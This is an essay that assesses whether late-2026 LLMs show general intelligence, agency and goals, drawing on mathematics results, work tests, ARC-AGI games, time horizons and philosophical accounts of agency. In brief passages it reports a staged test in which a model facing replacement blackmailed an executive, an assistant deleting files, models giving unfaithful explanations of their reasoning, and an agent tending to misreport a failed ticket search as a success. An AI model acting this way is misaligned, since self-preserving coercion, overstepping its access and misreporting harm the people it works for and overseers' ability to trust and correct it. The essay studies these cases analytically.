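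**The same behaviour can have different causes.** In the 1960s, psychologists trained pigeons to pick out photographs with people in them, and the pigeons could then do it with new photographs. Nobody infers from this that pigeons reason as people do. In a more recent study, LLMs and people rated the reliability of news sources. Their verdicts often agreed, but when the evidence was thin or conflicting, people tended to withhold judgement, while the models tended to answer confidently even when the input stated that the evidence was uncertain.

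This study weakens the *Nature* group's case more than the pigeon evidence does. It found a difference in behaviour, which the group has to count as evidence. The pigeons show only that success at one task needn't carry over to others, and the group's case rests on success at thousands of tasks.

**Models depend on people.** Quattrociocchi and colleagues say that LLMs have no persistent goals, struggle with long chains of reasoning, and need people to set their tasks and check their work. People still set most of the tasks, but the claim about long chains of reasoning is outdated now that agents often complete day-long programming jobs.

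**AI mathematics is recombination.** By early 2026, LLMs had solved several open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Quattrociocchi and colleagues, citing Terence Tao and other mathematicians, replied that these solutions mainly showed an ability to "rapidly search, recombine, and iterate over existing techniques". Some of the problems had stayed open because they were obscure rather than deep.

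### What happened in mathematics

The last point was reasonable when they made it. In August 2026, Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* still described such problems as the source of AI's greatest mathematical successes.

On 6 October OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, report that the model fully solved 63 per cent of these problems and solved special cases of another 27 per cent. For 42 per cent, it produced a complete proof in Lean, a language that lets software check every step. OpenAI withdrew three proofs within days and repaired 14 others. A typical result took about three hours of ordinary computing. The model had tried about 4,000 problems, so it made progress on roughly one in eleven.

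One of the results concerns the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. Under the Riemann hypothesis, all the zeros that matter lie on a single line, where a number called the real part equals 1/2. Until October, mathematicians could rule out zeros only in a sliver at the edge of the region where they might lie. The model proved that no zero has a real part above 7/8.

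The paper describes its contribution as making two existing methods compatible, which is close to the recombination the sceptics had described. But the mathematician Frank Calegari, whom Leech and colleagues quote, called it an intermediate result that "no one ever imagined would be proved" without the Riemann hypothesis itself. On 20 November the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, proved the hypothesis too. *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?* (Pagel, 2026) reports that the formal proof in Lean runs to 17 million lines.

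Human mathematicians also recombine known methods. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Roman Sauer says that mathematicians are said to have only a few tricks each, which they reuse. One of his is to replace a geometrical space with an object from ergodic theory, a different field. He found this trick in OpenAI's solutions to two problems that he thought could hardly be further apart, and he calls the solutions "deeply creative". The computer scientist Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, also says the papers contain "clever new ideas", though he knows of no direct practical use for any of them.

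The model also succeeded on problems that had already drawn attention. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and found that 32 of the top 100 were resolved in the previous six months, during the wave of AI results, more than from 1992 to 2025 combined. Counterexamples, which a machine might find by searching through many cases, made up about a fifth of the AI results among the top 300 problems, compared with about a quarter of human results over the past decade.

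So the sixth point is no longer a reason to discount AI mathematics. If recombining known techniques can settle the Riemann hypothesis, then recombination is a large part of what we admire in mathematicians. Maudlin gives less credit for imitation, but that hardly applies here either, because nobody had written these proofs before. In mathematics the models have arguably reached the *Nature* group's third tier, which the group had said they didn't need to reach to count as generally intelligent.

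General intelligence also requires breadth, however. Mathematics suits machines unusually well because the problem is clear from the start and software can check the answer. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) predicted in September that new models would do best where answers can be verified and would struggle with open-ended real-world tasks.

### Trying the models on ordinary work

Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, tested something close to that prediction. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models tasks from Epoch's own work, and graders judged the results by hand against what Epoch expects of its employees. No model met that standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 per cent, 17 points behind Claude Fable 5.2. However, two Claude models matched a contractor on one task, analysing a data centre.

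Most adults would also fail to meet the standard of a specialist research group, so the result doesn't refute the argument in *Nature*, which compares LLMs with ordinary individuals. It does count against the claim that AI now outperforms people at most valuable work, although the tasks came from a single employer.

The two best models are roughly level on Epoch's index of benchmark scores but were 17 points apart on its research tasks, which is good evidence that benchmarks can mislead. The kinds of failure also support Quattrociocchi and colleagues. Models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts, had difficulty picking out the most important findings, and preferred their own output to better work by people. Models with these weaknesses would still need supervision, even though they know a great deal.

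Mollick, who had early access to Fable 5.2, came to a similar view. He calls the model "jagged" AGI because it does expert work in one part of a task and falls well behind people in another. He adds that the gaps are no longer mainly simple errors or hallucinations, which makes them harder to describe.

### Learning a game without the rules

For years critics could point to the ARC-AGI puzzles as something that people learn quickly and LLMs don't. The latest version, ARC-AGI-3, consists of small turn-based games without instructions. A player has to explore, find out what the actions do, work out the goal, and plan how to reach it. People can solve all the games.

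Progress in 2026 was very fast. Pixel Magazine's *GPT-6 Astra baralha benchmarks, mas acelera previsão de AGI* (2026) reports scores of 7.8 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's previous model, and 30.2 per cent for Claude Opus 5. In September GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent with ARC Prize's standard software and 99.9 per cent with software that suited it better. It used fewer actions than the median human player on 96 per cent of the levels. François Chollet, who created the tests, said that progress was twice as fast as he had expected and brought forward his forecast for AGI. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 100 per cent by December with the better-suited kind of software.

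There was disagreement about why the score rose from 62.7 per cent with the standard software to 99.9 per cent with another set-up. The standard software carries forward only the notes a model writes down, while the other set-up also preserves the model's reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, attributes the higher score to the software. The software does account for the extra 37 points, but it supplied memory, not advice about the games, and human players can also remember their reasoning between moves. The higher score is the fairer comparison if the question is what the whole system can do.

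ARC Prize also reports that Astra turned each unfamiliar game into a compact set of logical rules and invented a shorthand to keep track of the position. Marcus, who had argued for years that AI needs symbolic models of this kind, called the result a vindication and the system a genuine advance. He denied that it proved AGI and said the key question was how robust the ability is.

Astra's efficiency was measured only within each game, after it had already trained on more text than anyone could read in many lifetimes. The result refutes the claim that LLMs can't quickly learn something new. But a ten-year-old, with only ten years of experience, still learns from far less data overall, and small-grid games are a narrow sample of the skills people can acquire.

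### Learning that lasts

Astra's software stores what the model learns about a game as text and reasoning. The weights don't change, so if someone deletes this record, the model has to start again.

Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training by reward), regards this as a fundamental fault. In Sequoia Capital's interview *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* (2026), he says that LLMs make up about a quarter of intelligence, and finds it odd to claim PhD-level expertise for something that no longer learns. He and Javed, his former student, argue that the world is vastly more complex than any mind, so every mind has to rely on approximations and keep adjusting them to the part of the world it is in. Javed gives the example of people who lose the sense that tells them where their limbs are. At first they can't walk, but over two or three years they relearn how by watching their feet.

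Developers could keep training a model while people use it, but adjusting all the weights to fit one new example damages what the model already knows, a problem researchers call catastrophic forgetting. A company can avoid this by collecting data from thousands of users and training on it all at once, as the makers of the coding tool Cursor do for one of their models. That doesn't help someone who wants to teach their own copy one particular thing.

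Sutton and Javed propose two remedies. In the simplest kind of training, each weight *w*ᵢ changes according to

*w*ᵢ ← *w*ᵢ − α · ∂*L*/∂*w*ᵢ

where *L* is the error, the derivative shows how the error depends on that weight, and α is a step size that all the weights share. Sutton and Javed would replace α with a separate αᵢ for each weight and have the system learn these values as well. Most would become tiny, so a new example would change only the few weights that should move. They would also keep adding new units with random weights. An ordinary network gets all its randomness at the start and gradually uses it up, and then it has trouble learning anything really new.

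Sutton calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable", so by his own account it is only a practical barrier. He has founded a company to sell a solution, which Javed says would require training a new model from scratch. Nobody has yet shown that the solution works at the scale of a leading LLM.

How much this matters for general intelligence again depends on the definition. David Duffy, another commenter at Daily Nous, compares LLMs to people with Korsakoff's syndrome, who have great difficulty forming new memories. He doesn't think such a deficit shows a lack of general intelligence. Most people would agree, but few would hire someone who had to relearn the job from notes every morning. The deficit is serious if general intelligence is defined by the ability to work or to learn.

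Doubts like Sutton's were common among researchers not long ago. In a survey published by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) in March 2025, 76 per cent of respondents thought it unlikely or very unlikely that scaling up current approaches would lead to AGI. They answered before any model had solved a famous open problem in mathematics or learned unfamiliar games as efficiently as people. Their forecast may still be correct. Developers have added new training methods and better harnesses as well as scale, so even an undisputed AGI wouldn't show that scaling alone had been enough.

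### Reliability and guessing

The *Nature* group is right that people make mistakes too, but what a system can do alone depends on how often it makes them and whether it detects them. Suppose an agent has a 98 per cent chance of getting each step of a 50-step task right. If errors are independent and nothing catches them, it will finish without a mistake only about 36 per cent of the time (0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.36). The best models do about this well on a single try at the easy questions in *Humanity's First Exam*.

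This arithmetic doesn't apply to an agent that can check its own work. A programming agent can try again when a test fails, and Lean rejects faulty proofs. Such checks probably explain much of the contrast between the mathematical results and Epoch's research tasks, where no program can detect that a model has missed the main finding.

Guessing is a separate problem from making mistakes. One reader of Daily Nous remarked that a philosophy professor can usually tell which of their answers are shaky, while an LLM's errors are much harder to predict. The confident verdicts on news sources are errors of this kind. Adam Kalai and colleagues argued in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that developers encourage guessing by how they grade models. On a test with four options per question and no penalty for errors, a model that guesses at 100 questions it can't answer will gain about 25 marks,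 while one that answers "I don't know" will gain none. If they are right, guessing isn't inevitable in these networks, and different marking should reduce it.

### Does written reasoning show how a model thinks?

The strongest models write out intermediate steps before they answer, but these steps aren't always an accurate record of how they reached the answer, so they aren't always reliable evidence of general intelligence. In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues gave models sample questions whose correct answer was always option A. The models then tended to choose A for new questions too, and their explanations gave plausible reasons for the answer but almost never mentioned the pattern. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude how it had added 36 and 59. Its explanation was the carry-the-one method taught in schools, though its internal mechanisms had worked differently.

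Outsiders often can't examine a model's full reasoning. OpenAI published what it called reasoning traces for only ten of its October results, and Leech and colleagues object that these were summaries of the model's attempts.

People are not much better than language models at explaining their own thinking. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson reported that shoppers who compared four identical pairs of stockings tended to prefer the pair on the far right. The shoppers said they chose it for its quality, and none mentioned its position. Inaccurate accounts of one's own thinking therefore don't rule out general intelligence, since people give them too.

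An unfaithful explanation is still a reason not to trust a model's account of why it did something. But the written steps can be essential to an answer even if they leave things out, because a transformer can't solve some problems without them. A mathematician can check a proof line by line without knowing how the model produced it.

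## Agency: acting for effects, and acting for oneself

A system that can prove theorems may still do nothing until someone asks it to. Many people conclude that LLMs lack agency, but the word has weaker and stronger meanings, and a machine can have agency in one sense and lack it in another. Three machines help to separate them:

- a thermostat, which turns the heating on when a room gets too cold and off when it gets too warm
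- a chatbot that answers one question, such as why a program keeps crashing
- an LLM agent that spends a day on a software project, reading files, changing code and running tests until a new feature works

### Learning what leads to what

The philosopher Patrick Butlin gives the least demanding account. In *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency* (2023), he argued that systems that learn from rewards can meet plausible conditions for minimal agency, and he later extended the idea to LLMs. As Millière and Buckner summarise his view, agency requires the ability to learn which outputs have "instrumental value", because they help to reach a goal several steps later, and to choose them for that reason. For someone who wants to slice bread, opening a drawer has instrumental value if the knife is inside.

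The system has to learn this for itself. *Do Language Agents Have Wellbeing?*, a set of teaching slides on Butlin's view and a rival one, explains which systems this condition excludes. An image classifier fails because it only learns to match pictures with labels. A machine also fails if its useful behaviour comes entirely from what its designer knew, or if it improves once by luck.

The thermostat therefore isn't an agent. Its designer knew that boilers warm rooms, but the thermostat never learned this, and it would keep switching on a broken boiler for years. A newer model that learned by trial when to start the heating to have the house warm by seven would come closer to meeting Butlin's standard, which shows how little Butlin requires.

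Whether a chatbot counts as an agent depends on its training. Butlin regards a model that has only been pretrained as a borderline case. Post-training on human ratings strengthens the case for agency, because it favours early words that lead to a good answer. But this training usually rewards single replies rather than whole conversations, so the chatbot may learn to begin an explanation well without learning to ask a question that would help ten turns later.

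Agents pass this test more clearly. One of Butlin's cases is a simulated town with 25 characters, each run by an LLM. At every time step, software gathers a character's biography, goals and relevant memories, asks the LLM what the character should do next, and carries out the answer. One character whose goal was to plan a Valentine's Day party invited others, collected suggestions and coordinated the event. Butlin's clearest case is Reflexion, a kind of agent that assesses its failed attempts and uses the assessment in its next attempt. The software agent does much the same when it renames a function, a test fails, and it then searches for every other place that uses the old name.

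### Five dimensions

Dung, in *Understanding Artificial Agency*, published in 2024, thinks that no single condition can do everything we want from the idea of agency. He proposes five dimensions, so that each system has a profile:

- Goal-directedness: the system brings about certain states in many situations and restores them when something disturbs them. At a higher level, it compares the expected results of its possible actions and does not rely on habit.
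- Autonomy: the system starts its own behaviour. At a higher level, what it does depends more on what it has learned than on what its designers built in.
- Efficacy: the system changes the world without needing someone else to act on its output.
- Planning: the system chooses steps that depend on one another, over short or long periods.
- Intentionality: the system acts for reasons. Dung thinks this takes beliefs, and probably also the ability to reflect on one's reasons and to endorse or reject them.

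Dung doesn't discuss these three machines together, but his definitions give roughly the following results.

| | Thermostat | Chatbot answering one question | LLM agent working for a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal-directedness | Minimal: it restores one temperature | Some: it turns very different questions into helpful answers | More: it keeps working towards the feature when obstacles come up |
| Autonomy | It acts without a prompt but learns nothing | It has learned a great deal but waits for the question | It needs a request, then runs for hours |
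| Efficacy | High: it heats a real room unsupervised | None: a person has to use the answer | Some: it changes files and runs programs, usually with a person supervising |
| Planning | None | Within one answer | Over hours |
| Intentionality | None | Disputed | Disputed |

Dung expects results that may seem absurd, such as a thermostat scoring higher than a chatbot on efficacy, and they are why he doesn't add the scores together. He also gives the example of people with locked-in syndrome, who can move only their eyes. They have very little efficacy but score as high as anyone on the other dimensions of agency.

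A low efficacy score may reflect a system's connections more than its abilities. Engineers can put the network behind a chatbot in a harness with access to files and a command line, and its efficacy rises from none to a good deal without a change to any of its weights, so its low efficacy before was not evidence of a limit on the network.

The last row is harder to fill in. A software agent may write that a test is failing because two modules use different date formats, change one of them, and drop the explanation when the test fails again. That looks like acting for a reason and revising it. But a model's written reasons don't always match what produced its output, and philosophers disagree about whether LLMs have beliefs at all. Dung also assumes that acting for reasons doesn't require consciousness, which he admits is controversial.

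### Making and maintaining oneself

Barandiaran and Almendros (2024), in *Transforming Agency*, set a much stricter standard for agency. They belong to the enactive tradition, which explains minds by how living things keep themselves alive. Their main example of an agent is a bacterium swimming towards sugar. Its metabolism makes its parts, including the membrane that separates it from its surroundings. It has to keep making them to survive, so sugar is good for it and poison is bad, and it moves accordingly.

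From this they derive an argument about LLMs:

1. An agent must produce itself, or at least sustain itself, and so distinguish itself from its environment.
2. The norms by which it succeeds or fails must come from what it needs in order to continue.
3. It must be the source of its interaction with the environment and not merely respond to it.
4. An LLM does not produce or sustain itself.
5. It does not generate its own norms.
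6. It is at most partly the source of what it does.
7. So an LLM is not an agent.

Premise 4 is true. Companies build the network, power it and repair the hardware, and nothing it outputs keeps it in existence. Barandiaran and Almendros add that it is hard to say whether "it" is the text passing through, the fixed operations that transform the text, or the chips, which work the same way whatever they compute. The software agent has a clearer boundary, since it consists of the network, the harness and the files, but these would continue to exist even if the feature never worked.

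To support premise 5, they point out that developers choose the measure of error that training reduces, so it is external to the system. They also argue that ChatGPT never notices a mistake unless someone prompts it to look, which they take as a sign that it has no norms of its own. That evidence is out of date, because the software agent detects failed tests and corrects its work unprompted. But the premise doesn't depend on that evidence, because an agent can detect a failure that isn't bad for the agent itself, just as a smoke alarm detects a fire.

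They qualify premise 6 themselves. They compare a chatbot's response to a prompt to something rolling downhill, but add that an LLM's output becomes part of its next input, so the system can partly reshape the hill as it rolls. They accept that harnesses increase this effect.

The first two premises are the ones to dispute because they define agency in a way that rules out all three machines for the same reason. Barandiaran and Almendros defend these premises by saying that a weaker definition can't separate actions from mere events. For example, reaching for a bike is an action, and being blown towards it by the wind is not. However, Butlin's account can also make this distinction. Someone reaches for the bike because they have learned that it will get them somewhere, whereas being blown towards it doesn't depend on anything they have learned.

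Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil (2024), in *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models*, reach the opposite conclusion about the bacterium. They say that an agent is something that things can be "up to". It is up to a cat whether it pushes a glass off the table, but not whether it sheds hair. What is up to the cat depends partly on what it has learned and achieved as an individual. Single-celled organisms maintain themselves, but on their view such organisms' reactions depend entirely on what kind of organism they are, so a bacterium lacks the autonomy that agents have.

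Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil concluded that LLMs were "not agents yet", but they did not require an agent to be alive or conscious. They suggested combining the memory of the simulated town's characters with tools for running experiments. Many current agents have both memory and tools. Two copies of the same network that have kept notes on different projects for months will handle the same request differently because of what happened to each. This meets part of the condition for agency, though van Lier and Muñoz-Gil also expect an agent to form goals.

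Acting for oneself and learning how to get results are different properties, which happen to go together in cats and people. The bacterium acts for itself but learns very little about how to get results. The software agent is good at getting results but has nothing to gain from them. The bacterium therefore counts as an agent on an account that starts from self-maintenance, and the software agent counts as one on an account that starts from learning.

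#### Could a machine meet the strict standard?

People often pursue goals that do nothing for their survival, and a hunger striker pursues one that threatens it. Barandiaran and Almendros can explain this because they allow a second kind of self-maintenance. A person is also a network of habits that keep one another going, and someone who struggles to finish a philosophy paper is maintaining their identity as a philosopher.

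This answer makes the standard easier for a machine to meet. If a self can consist of habits rather than a metabolism, it is no longer obvious that software couldn't have one. A software agent whose notes guide its work, and whose work includes checking, extending and protecting those notes, would have a weak version of the same circular pattern.

Defenders of the strict standard can reply that the agent would lose nothing if someone deleted the notes. Birhane and McGann (2024) make this point central to *Large Models of What?* and call the missing property precariousness. A living body is always breaking down and must act to continue, which is why things matter to it. They think LLMs can't be linguistic agents in the human way "in their present form", and that current architectures probably rule it out in principle.

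Even so, none of the three conditions mentions carbon or cells. A robot that had to find its own power and replace its own worn parts, and that stopped for good if it failed, would meet at least some of them. The argument gives a reason to deny that today's LLMs are agents in the strict sense, but it does not rule out machine agency in principle.

### A limit on ability or a difference in kind?

A system might fail the strict standard and still do everything an agent can do. Barandiaran and Almendros largely accept this. They distinguish actions, whose purpose belongs to the one who acts, from operations, which an observer can interpret as serving a purpose. Writing a summary is an action when a person does it and an operation when an LLM does it, even if the summaries are identical. They call ChatGPT a "library-that-talks" and an automaton, which can carry out long sequences of operations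 without supervision. They said it was an open empirical issue whether LLM agents could work "as if" they were genuine agents.

Birhane and McGann compare LLMs to an Airbus. Studying an Airbus teaches us nothing important about how hummingbirds fly, and they think an LLM's output is likewise a different phenomenon from human language. The comparison is a good warning against drawing conclusions about human language from LLMs. But an Airbus does fly, and it carries far more than a hummingbird can. If agency is like flight, a machine may not need a metabolism to run a project.

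One argument that acting for oneself does matter for ability is that an animal has to deal with anything that threatens it, including things nobody foresaw, whereas a system working towards someone else's goal may overlook whatever the instructions leave out. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* (2026) offers a related explanation based on how brains and LLM agents came about. Brains developed to control bodies and became good at prediction as a by-product, whereas developers of LLM agents first train a network to predict text and then attach tools for control. This creates a bottleneck where the network meets the harness, because the agent can respond only to what the harness passes on. It may therefore never learn about a problem that a person in the same office would notice at once.

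This argument describes a practical barrier. The same boundary also lets engineers swap tools and makes the system easier to oversee, and *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* treats the choice between designs as a trade-off. If the bottleneck were severe, agents should do badly on long tasks, where they have to notice and fix many problems without help.

### How long a task can an agent finish?

METR, a research group that tests AI systems, introduced the usual measure in 2025. Its researchers timed skilled people on tasks, mostly in software, that took from a few seconds to many hours. They gave the same tasks to AI agents and fitted a curve to the results:

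P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(ln *h* − ln *t*)))

Here *t* is the time a person needs for the task, β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and *h* is the model's time horizon. When *t* equals *h*, the exponent is zero and the chance of success is one half. For example, if β is 1 and the horizon is eight hours, the model succeeds on 80 per cent of two-hour tasks, half of eight-hour tasks and 20 per cent of 32-hour tasks.

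In early 2025 METR found a horizon of about 50 minutes for the best model it tested, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and estimated that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Three more doublings would bring the horizon to a little under seven hours by November 2026. The strongest models of late 2026 often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, so progress seems to have matched or exceeded the trend.

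The time horizon is easy to misread. It measures tasks by how long they take a person, and an agent may finish a day's work in an hour. A 50 per cent success rate is far below what most employers would accept from someone working alone. The tasks also come with clear instructions and a way to score the result, which much real work lacks.

Still, agents went from tasks of under an hour to tasks of a day without becoming any more able to produce and maintain themselves, as bacteria do. So a day of programming doesn't require that ability.

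### Agents that start things

A programming agent works for hours but usually begins with a request. Personal agents rely less on requests. OpenAI launched agents called Dots in September 2026, and Fortune reported that the company opened them in December to subscribers paying $20 a month. A Dot can browse the web, send email and make purchases on its own initiative, through the accounts its user has connected.

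A network computes only when software calls it, and in the simulated town the software also prompted each character at every step for its next action. A sceptic could say that the initiative therefore isn't real. But an agent is the whole loop, and a loop that checks the inbox every few minutes doesn't wait for its user to speak. We don't usually deny that an animal starts its own behaviour just because a rhythm in its body wakes it up. The Dot depends more importantly on the person who chose to set it up, connected the accounts and can disconnect them.

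These changes affect some of the verdicts that philosophers reached in 2024 and leave others alone.

| Verdict | What it rested on | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| LLMs have little autonomy (Dung) | ChatGPT did nothing until someone prompted it | Still true of a network by itself, but personal agents start tasks unprompted |
| LLMs lack efficacy (Dung) | They only produced text, which a person then had to act on | Agents change files, send messages and buy things, though they act directly on little outside computers |
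| It is too early to say whether LLM agents can work as if they were agents (Barandiaran and Almendros) | Agents scored far behind people and made poor complex plans | They often complete day-long software tasks |
| LLMs are not autonomous agents (Barandiaran and Almendros) | They don't maintain themselves or generate norms from their own needs | Unchanged |

Dung limited his claim that LLMs lacked efficacy to those nobody had "augmented", and it is still true of the bare network. But people now commonly use augmented LLMs. Millière and Buckner's 2026 survey still describes LLMs as closer to passive tools than to self-initiating actors, which fits a chatbot answering one question much better than it fits a Dot.

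### What acting in an office would take

In *AIs and Humans with Agency*, published in May 2026, the mathematician and computer vision researcher David Mumford argues that LLMs lack most of what agency needs. He defines agency as the power to act in the real world. For a machine that takes over an employee's job, he thinks this mostly means working with other people, planning with them and recognizing what they want and feel.

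People take about twenty years to develop this ability. Babies learn to coordinate hand and eye. At four or five, children come to understand that others have minds of their own, begin to remember past episodes and imagine future ones, and can play games that are fun for everyone. In adolescence, they learn to make plans with sub-plans and alternatives. Mumford connects these stages to the growth of myelin, the insulation around the brain's long-distance connections. Myelin grows rapidly in the first five years and again in adolescence. Many of the connections it insulates link the areas that handle the senses to the frontal lobe, which handles planning. Mumford compares an LLM to the back of the brain without the front.

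One of his examples of failure is OpenClaw, an assistant that runs on a user's own devices and can answer email and arrange meetings with little oversight. Most of what it did was helpful, but it sometimes deleted important files or replied in the wrong tone, and cautious users bought a separate laptop to run it on. In another example, an experiment at Anthropic, Claude ran an office vending machine. When an employee jokingly asked for a tungsten cube, Claude took the request as a sign of demand, stocked the cubes and lost money on them. In a third, a staged test, a model that was about to be replaced blackmailed an executive over an affair it had read about in his email.

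All of these systems had agency in Butlin's sense, since they took steps towards a goal. The agent running the vending machine even had instructions to earn enough to keep itself going, which is about as close as an LLM agent has come to the bacterium's situation. But the need was the experimenters' and not its own, because bankruptcy would have left the network unchanged. Claude's problem was that it didn't know engineers make jokes like this and don't want a second cube.

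Mumford's comparison with childhood is weaker as an argument about what machines must go through. Networks learned grammar from text, without the years of conversation that children need. He also doubts that deep learning can form plans, and prefers JEPA, a design by the AI researcher Yann LeCun that learns a compact description of a scene and predicts how actions will change it. But JEPA is a form of deep learning, and LLM agents already plan and carry out a day of programming.

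Mumford is more convincing about apprenticeship. He proposes a central LLM with many agents attached, which he names after Shesha, a many-headed serpent in Hindu mythology. Each agent would start as an apprentice, learning its co-workers' jobs and personalities and remembering its own mistakes. Most of this isn't written down, so an agent couldn't learn it by reading. Mumford admits that he doesn't know where the training data would come from. Programs that play games can practise against themselves, and robots can learn from videos of people working, but his best suggestion for social situations is novels.

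Until agents can learn a workplace in this way, people have to supply what the agents don't know. Someone has to decide what the software is for, describe the task, and say what the agent must not touch. According to Mumford, Anthropic advises developers to specify an agent's possible actions very precisely. Someone also has to check the result wherever no program can, as Epoch's graders did when they found that models had missed the main finding of a piece of research. In the software project, the agent can use tests to check that the new feature runs, but only the people who asked for it can say whether it is what they wanted.

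## Goals: assigned, learned or the system's own

When people ask an agent to add a feature to a program, they give it a goal in one sense of the word. Critics who say LLMs have no goals usually use the word differently, and so do people who fear that machines will develop goals nobody gave them.

### Four things called a goal

Suppose a traveller asks an LLM agent to find a train from Brussels to Vienna next Friday for less than 100 euros. "The agent's goal" could mean any of these:

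- The training objective: the score that the developers' procedure improved as it changed the network's weights. At first this was accuracy at predicting text, and later it was raters' approval or success at practice tasks.
- The assigned task: finding the ticket. The traveller can replace this goal by typing another sentence.
- A learned tendency: a stable direction in the agent's behaviour that training produced and that turns up in task after task. For example, an agent may tend to report good news because raters liked it.
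- A goal of its own: something the agent wants for itself, such as to keep running, whether or not anyone asks it to.

Now suppose the cheapest ticket costs 99 euros but also requires a 12-euro seat reservation. The agent should tell the traveller that nothing fits the budget. But a tendency to report good news may lead it to present the 99-euro ticket as a success. A hurried rater might even have rewarded that answer in training. So the agent can fail at its task while doing what training favoured, and we can explain this without supposing that it wants anything for itself.

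A system's own goal can differ from its training objective, though people often confuse the two. Similarly, a school that rewards marks may produce one pupil who loves chemistry, another who craves marks, and a third who crams before exams and cares about neither.

A learned tendency is harder to separate from a goal of the system's own, since people's wants also come from inheritance and upbringing. Much of the philosophical dispute is about what else a learned tendency would need to count as a want.

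### Sutton: predicting text changes nothing

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Richard Sutton*, recorded a well-known argument that LLMs have no goals at all. Sutton, the reinforcement learning pioneer who objects that LLMs stop learning, told him in September 2025 that having a goal is the essence of intelligence. His reasoning was roughly this:

1. A system is intelligent only if it can achieve goals.
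2. A goal has to be about changing the world.
3. An LLM learns to predict text, and predicting text doesn't change the world.
4. So an LLM has no goal and is not intelligent.

Patel suggested that predicting the next token was an LLM's goal. Sutton answered, "Tokens come at you, and if you predict them, you don't influence them." He also argued that without a goal there is no right thing to say, so an LLM has nothing to check its knowledge against. In reinforcement learning, the right action is the one that brings reward.

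Premise 3 is true of pretraining, because the next word in a training text stays the same whatever the network predicts. Post-training by reward is different, because the network produces the text itself and the reward depends on what it produced. Patel pointed out that a model had won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad and seemed to have the goal of getting the problems right. Sutton agreed that such a model can have the goal of finding a proof and that it is "in some way given that goal". But he thought mathematics was a special case, because it involves working out the consequences of known assumptions, whereas people have to act in the physical world to learn how it responds.

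That is a large concession, and it extends beyond mathematics. When developers reward a programming agent for a repair that passes its tests, the agent's commands have effects, because they change files, and the tests provide a standard for judging those effects that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the text. The agent's world is still very narrow compared with that of a squirrel, Sutton's favourite example of a learner.

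A system can keep a goal after it stops learning, as a chess program does when it still plays for checkmate after training. This would answer Sutton if he replied that the rewards stop when training ends. His argument holds for a network that has only been pretrained, but it is much weaker for the agents people now use.

### From answering a question to having a goal

According to interpretationism, a view associated with the philosopher Daniel Dennett, a system has beliefs and goals if attributing them is the best way to explain and predict its behaviour. Nobody can predict a chess program's next move by following the electrical signals in its chips, but someone who assumes that it wants to win can predict that it will take an undefended queen. On this view, the agent wants a cheap ticket to Vienna, because assuming that it does lets us predict that it will try a second website if the first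 is down. Saying that a thermostat wants something adds little, because we can predict its behaviour just as well from the rule that it switches on below 19 degrees.

Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, defend a related but bolder position. They start from the everyday observation that when someone asks ChatGPT for the capital of France, it answers. From there they argue:

1. ChatGPT answers questions.
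2. Answering a question is an action.
3. Anything that acts has intentions.
4. Anything that has an intention has the goal of carrying it out.
5. So ChatGPT has goals.

In a parallel argument, Cappelen and Dever infer knowledge from reliably correct answers, and belief from knowledge. They treat each step as good evidence for the next, not as a definition of it, so they don't claim that having a mind consists in giving good answers. To someone who accepts that an LLM answers questions but denies that it knows anything, they reply that teachers use exams to find out what students know.

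They also reply to several reasons for denying that LLMs have goals.

Even if developers trained a system to behave as it does, its aims can be just as real as those that come from evolution. Cappelen and Dever compare training, which strengthens the weights that score well and weakens the others, to the natural selection that gave hearts their function.

ChatGPT's goals could be its own even if it didn't choose them. Children get many of their interests from their parents, and those interests are still theirs. ChatGPT can also choose a goal. If someone gives it a chess position and asks it to decide whether to play to win or to lose, it can decide and play accordingly. Someone still has to ask, but people seldom choose their interests to satisfy some further interest either.

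Desire doesn't require pleasure, so a system that feels no pleasure could still have desires. Dever, for example, wants to run another 50-kilometre race but takes no pleasure in the idea of having run it.

These replies are good, but the argument depends on what "answers" means in the first step. If a speaking clock answers when it tells the time, then answering doesn't require intentions, and Blockhead can answer anything for an hour without having any. If answering does require intentions, a sceptic will deny that ChatGPT answers. Cappelen and Dever reply that billions of ordinary interactions are better evidence than any philosophical theory. But people also confided in ELIZA, so we shouldn't rely on the impression a conversation makes. Attributing goals to an LLM agent successfully predicts what it will do in situations that are new to it, which is better evidence than that impression.

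Even if the argument works, it shows only that LLMs have modest goals, such as answering a given question or being helpful to users. The first is an assigned task and the second is a learned tendency. Neither implies that an LLM has plans of its own between conversations.

### Is anything good or bad for it?

Butlin sets an easy standard for agency but a stricter one for whether anything matters to a system. Cappelen and Dever quote him and the philosopher Emanuel Viebahn as writing that "nothing is good or bad for" LLMs. If only a system that can be better or worse off can have real desires, this claim would mean that LLMs have none, however well they pursue their tasks.

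Psychologists test whether a rat is pursuing a goal by training it to press a lever for food, then making the food unattractive, for instance by letting the rat eat until it is full. If the rat then presses less, it was pressing to get the food; if it presses as much as before, it was acting out of habit. An LLM agent can pass a version of this test, because it will stop searching for trains when the traveller it is working for decides to fly. But the food had value for the rat, whereas the train ticket lost its value for the traveller and never had any for the agent.

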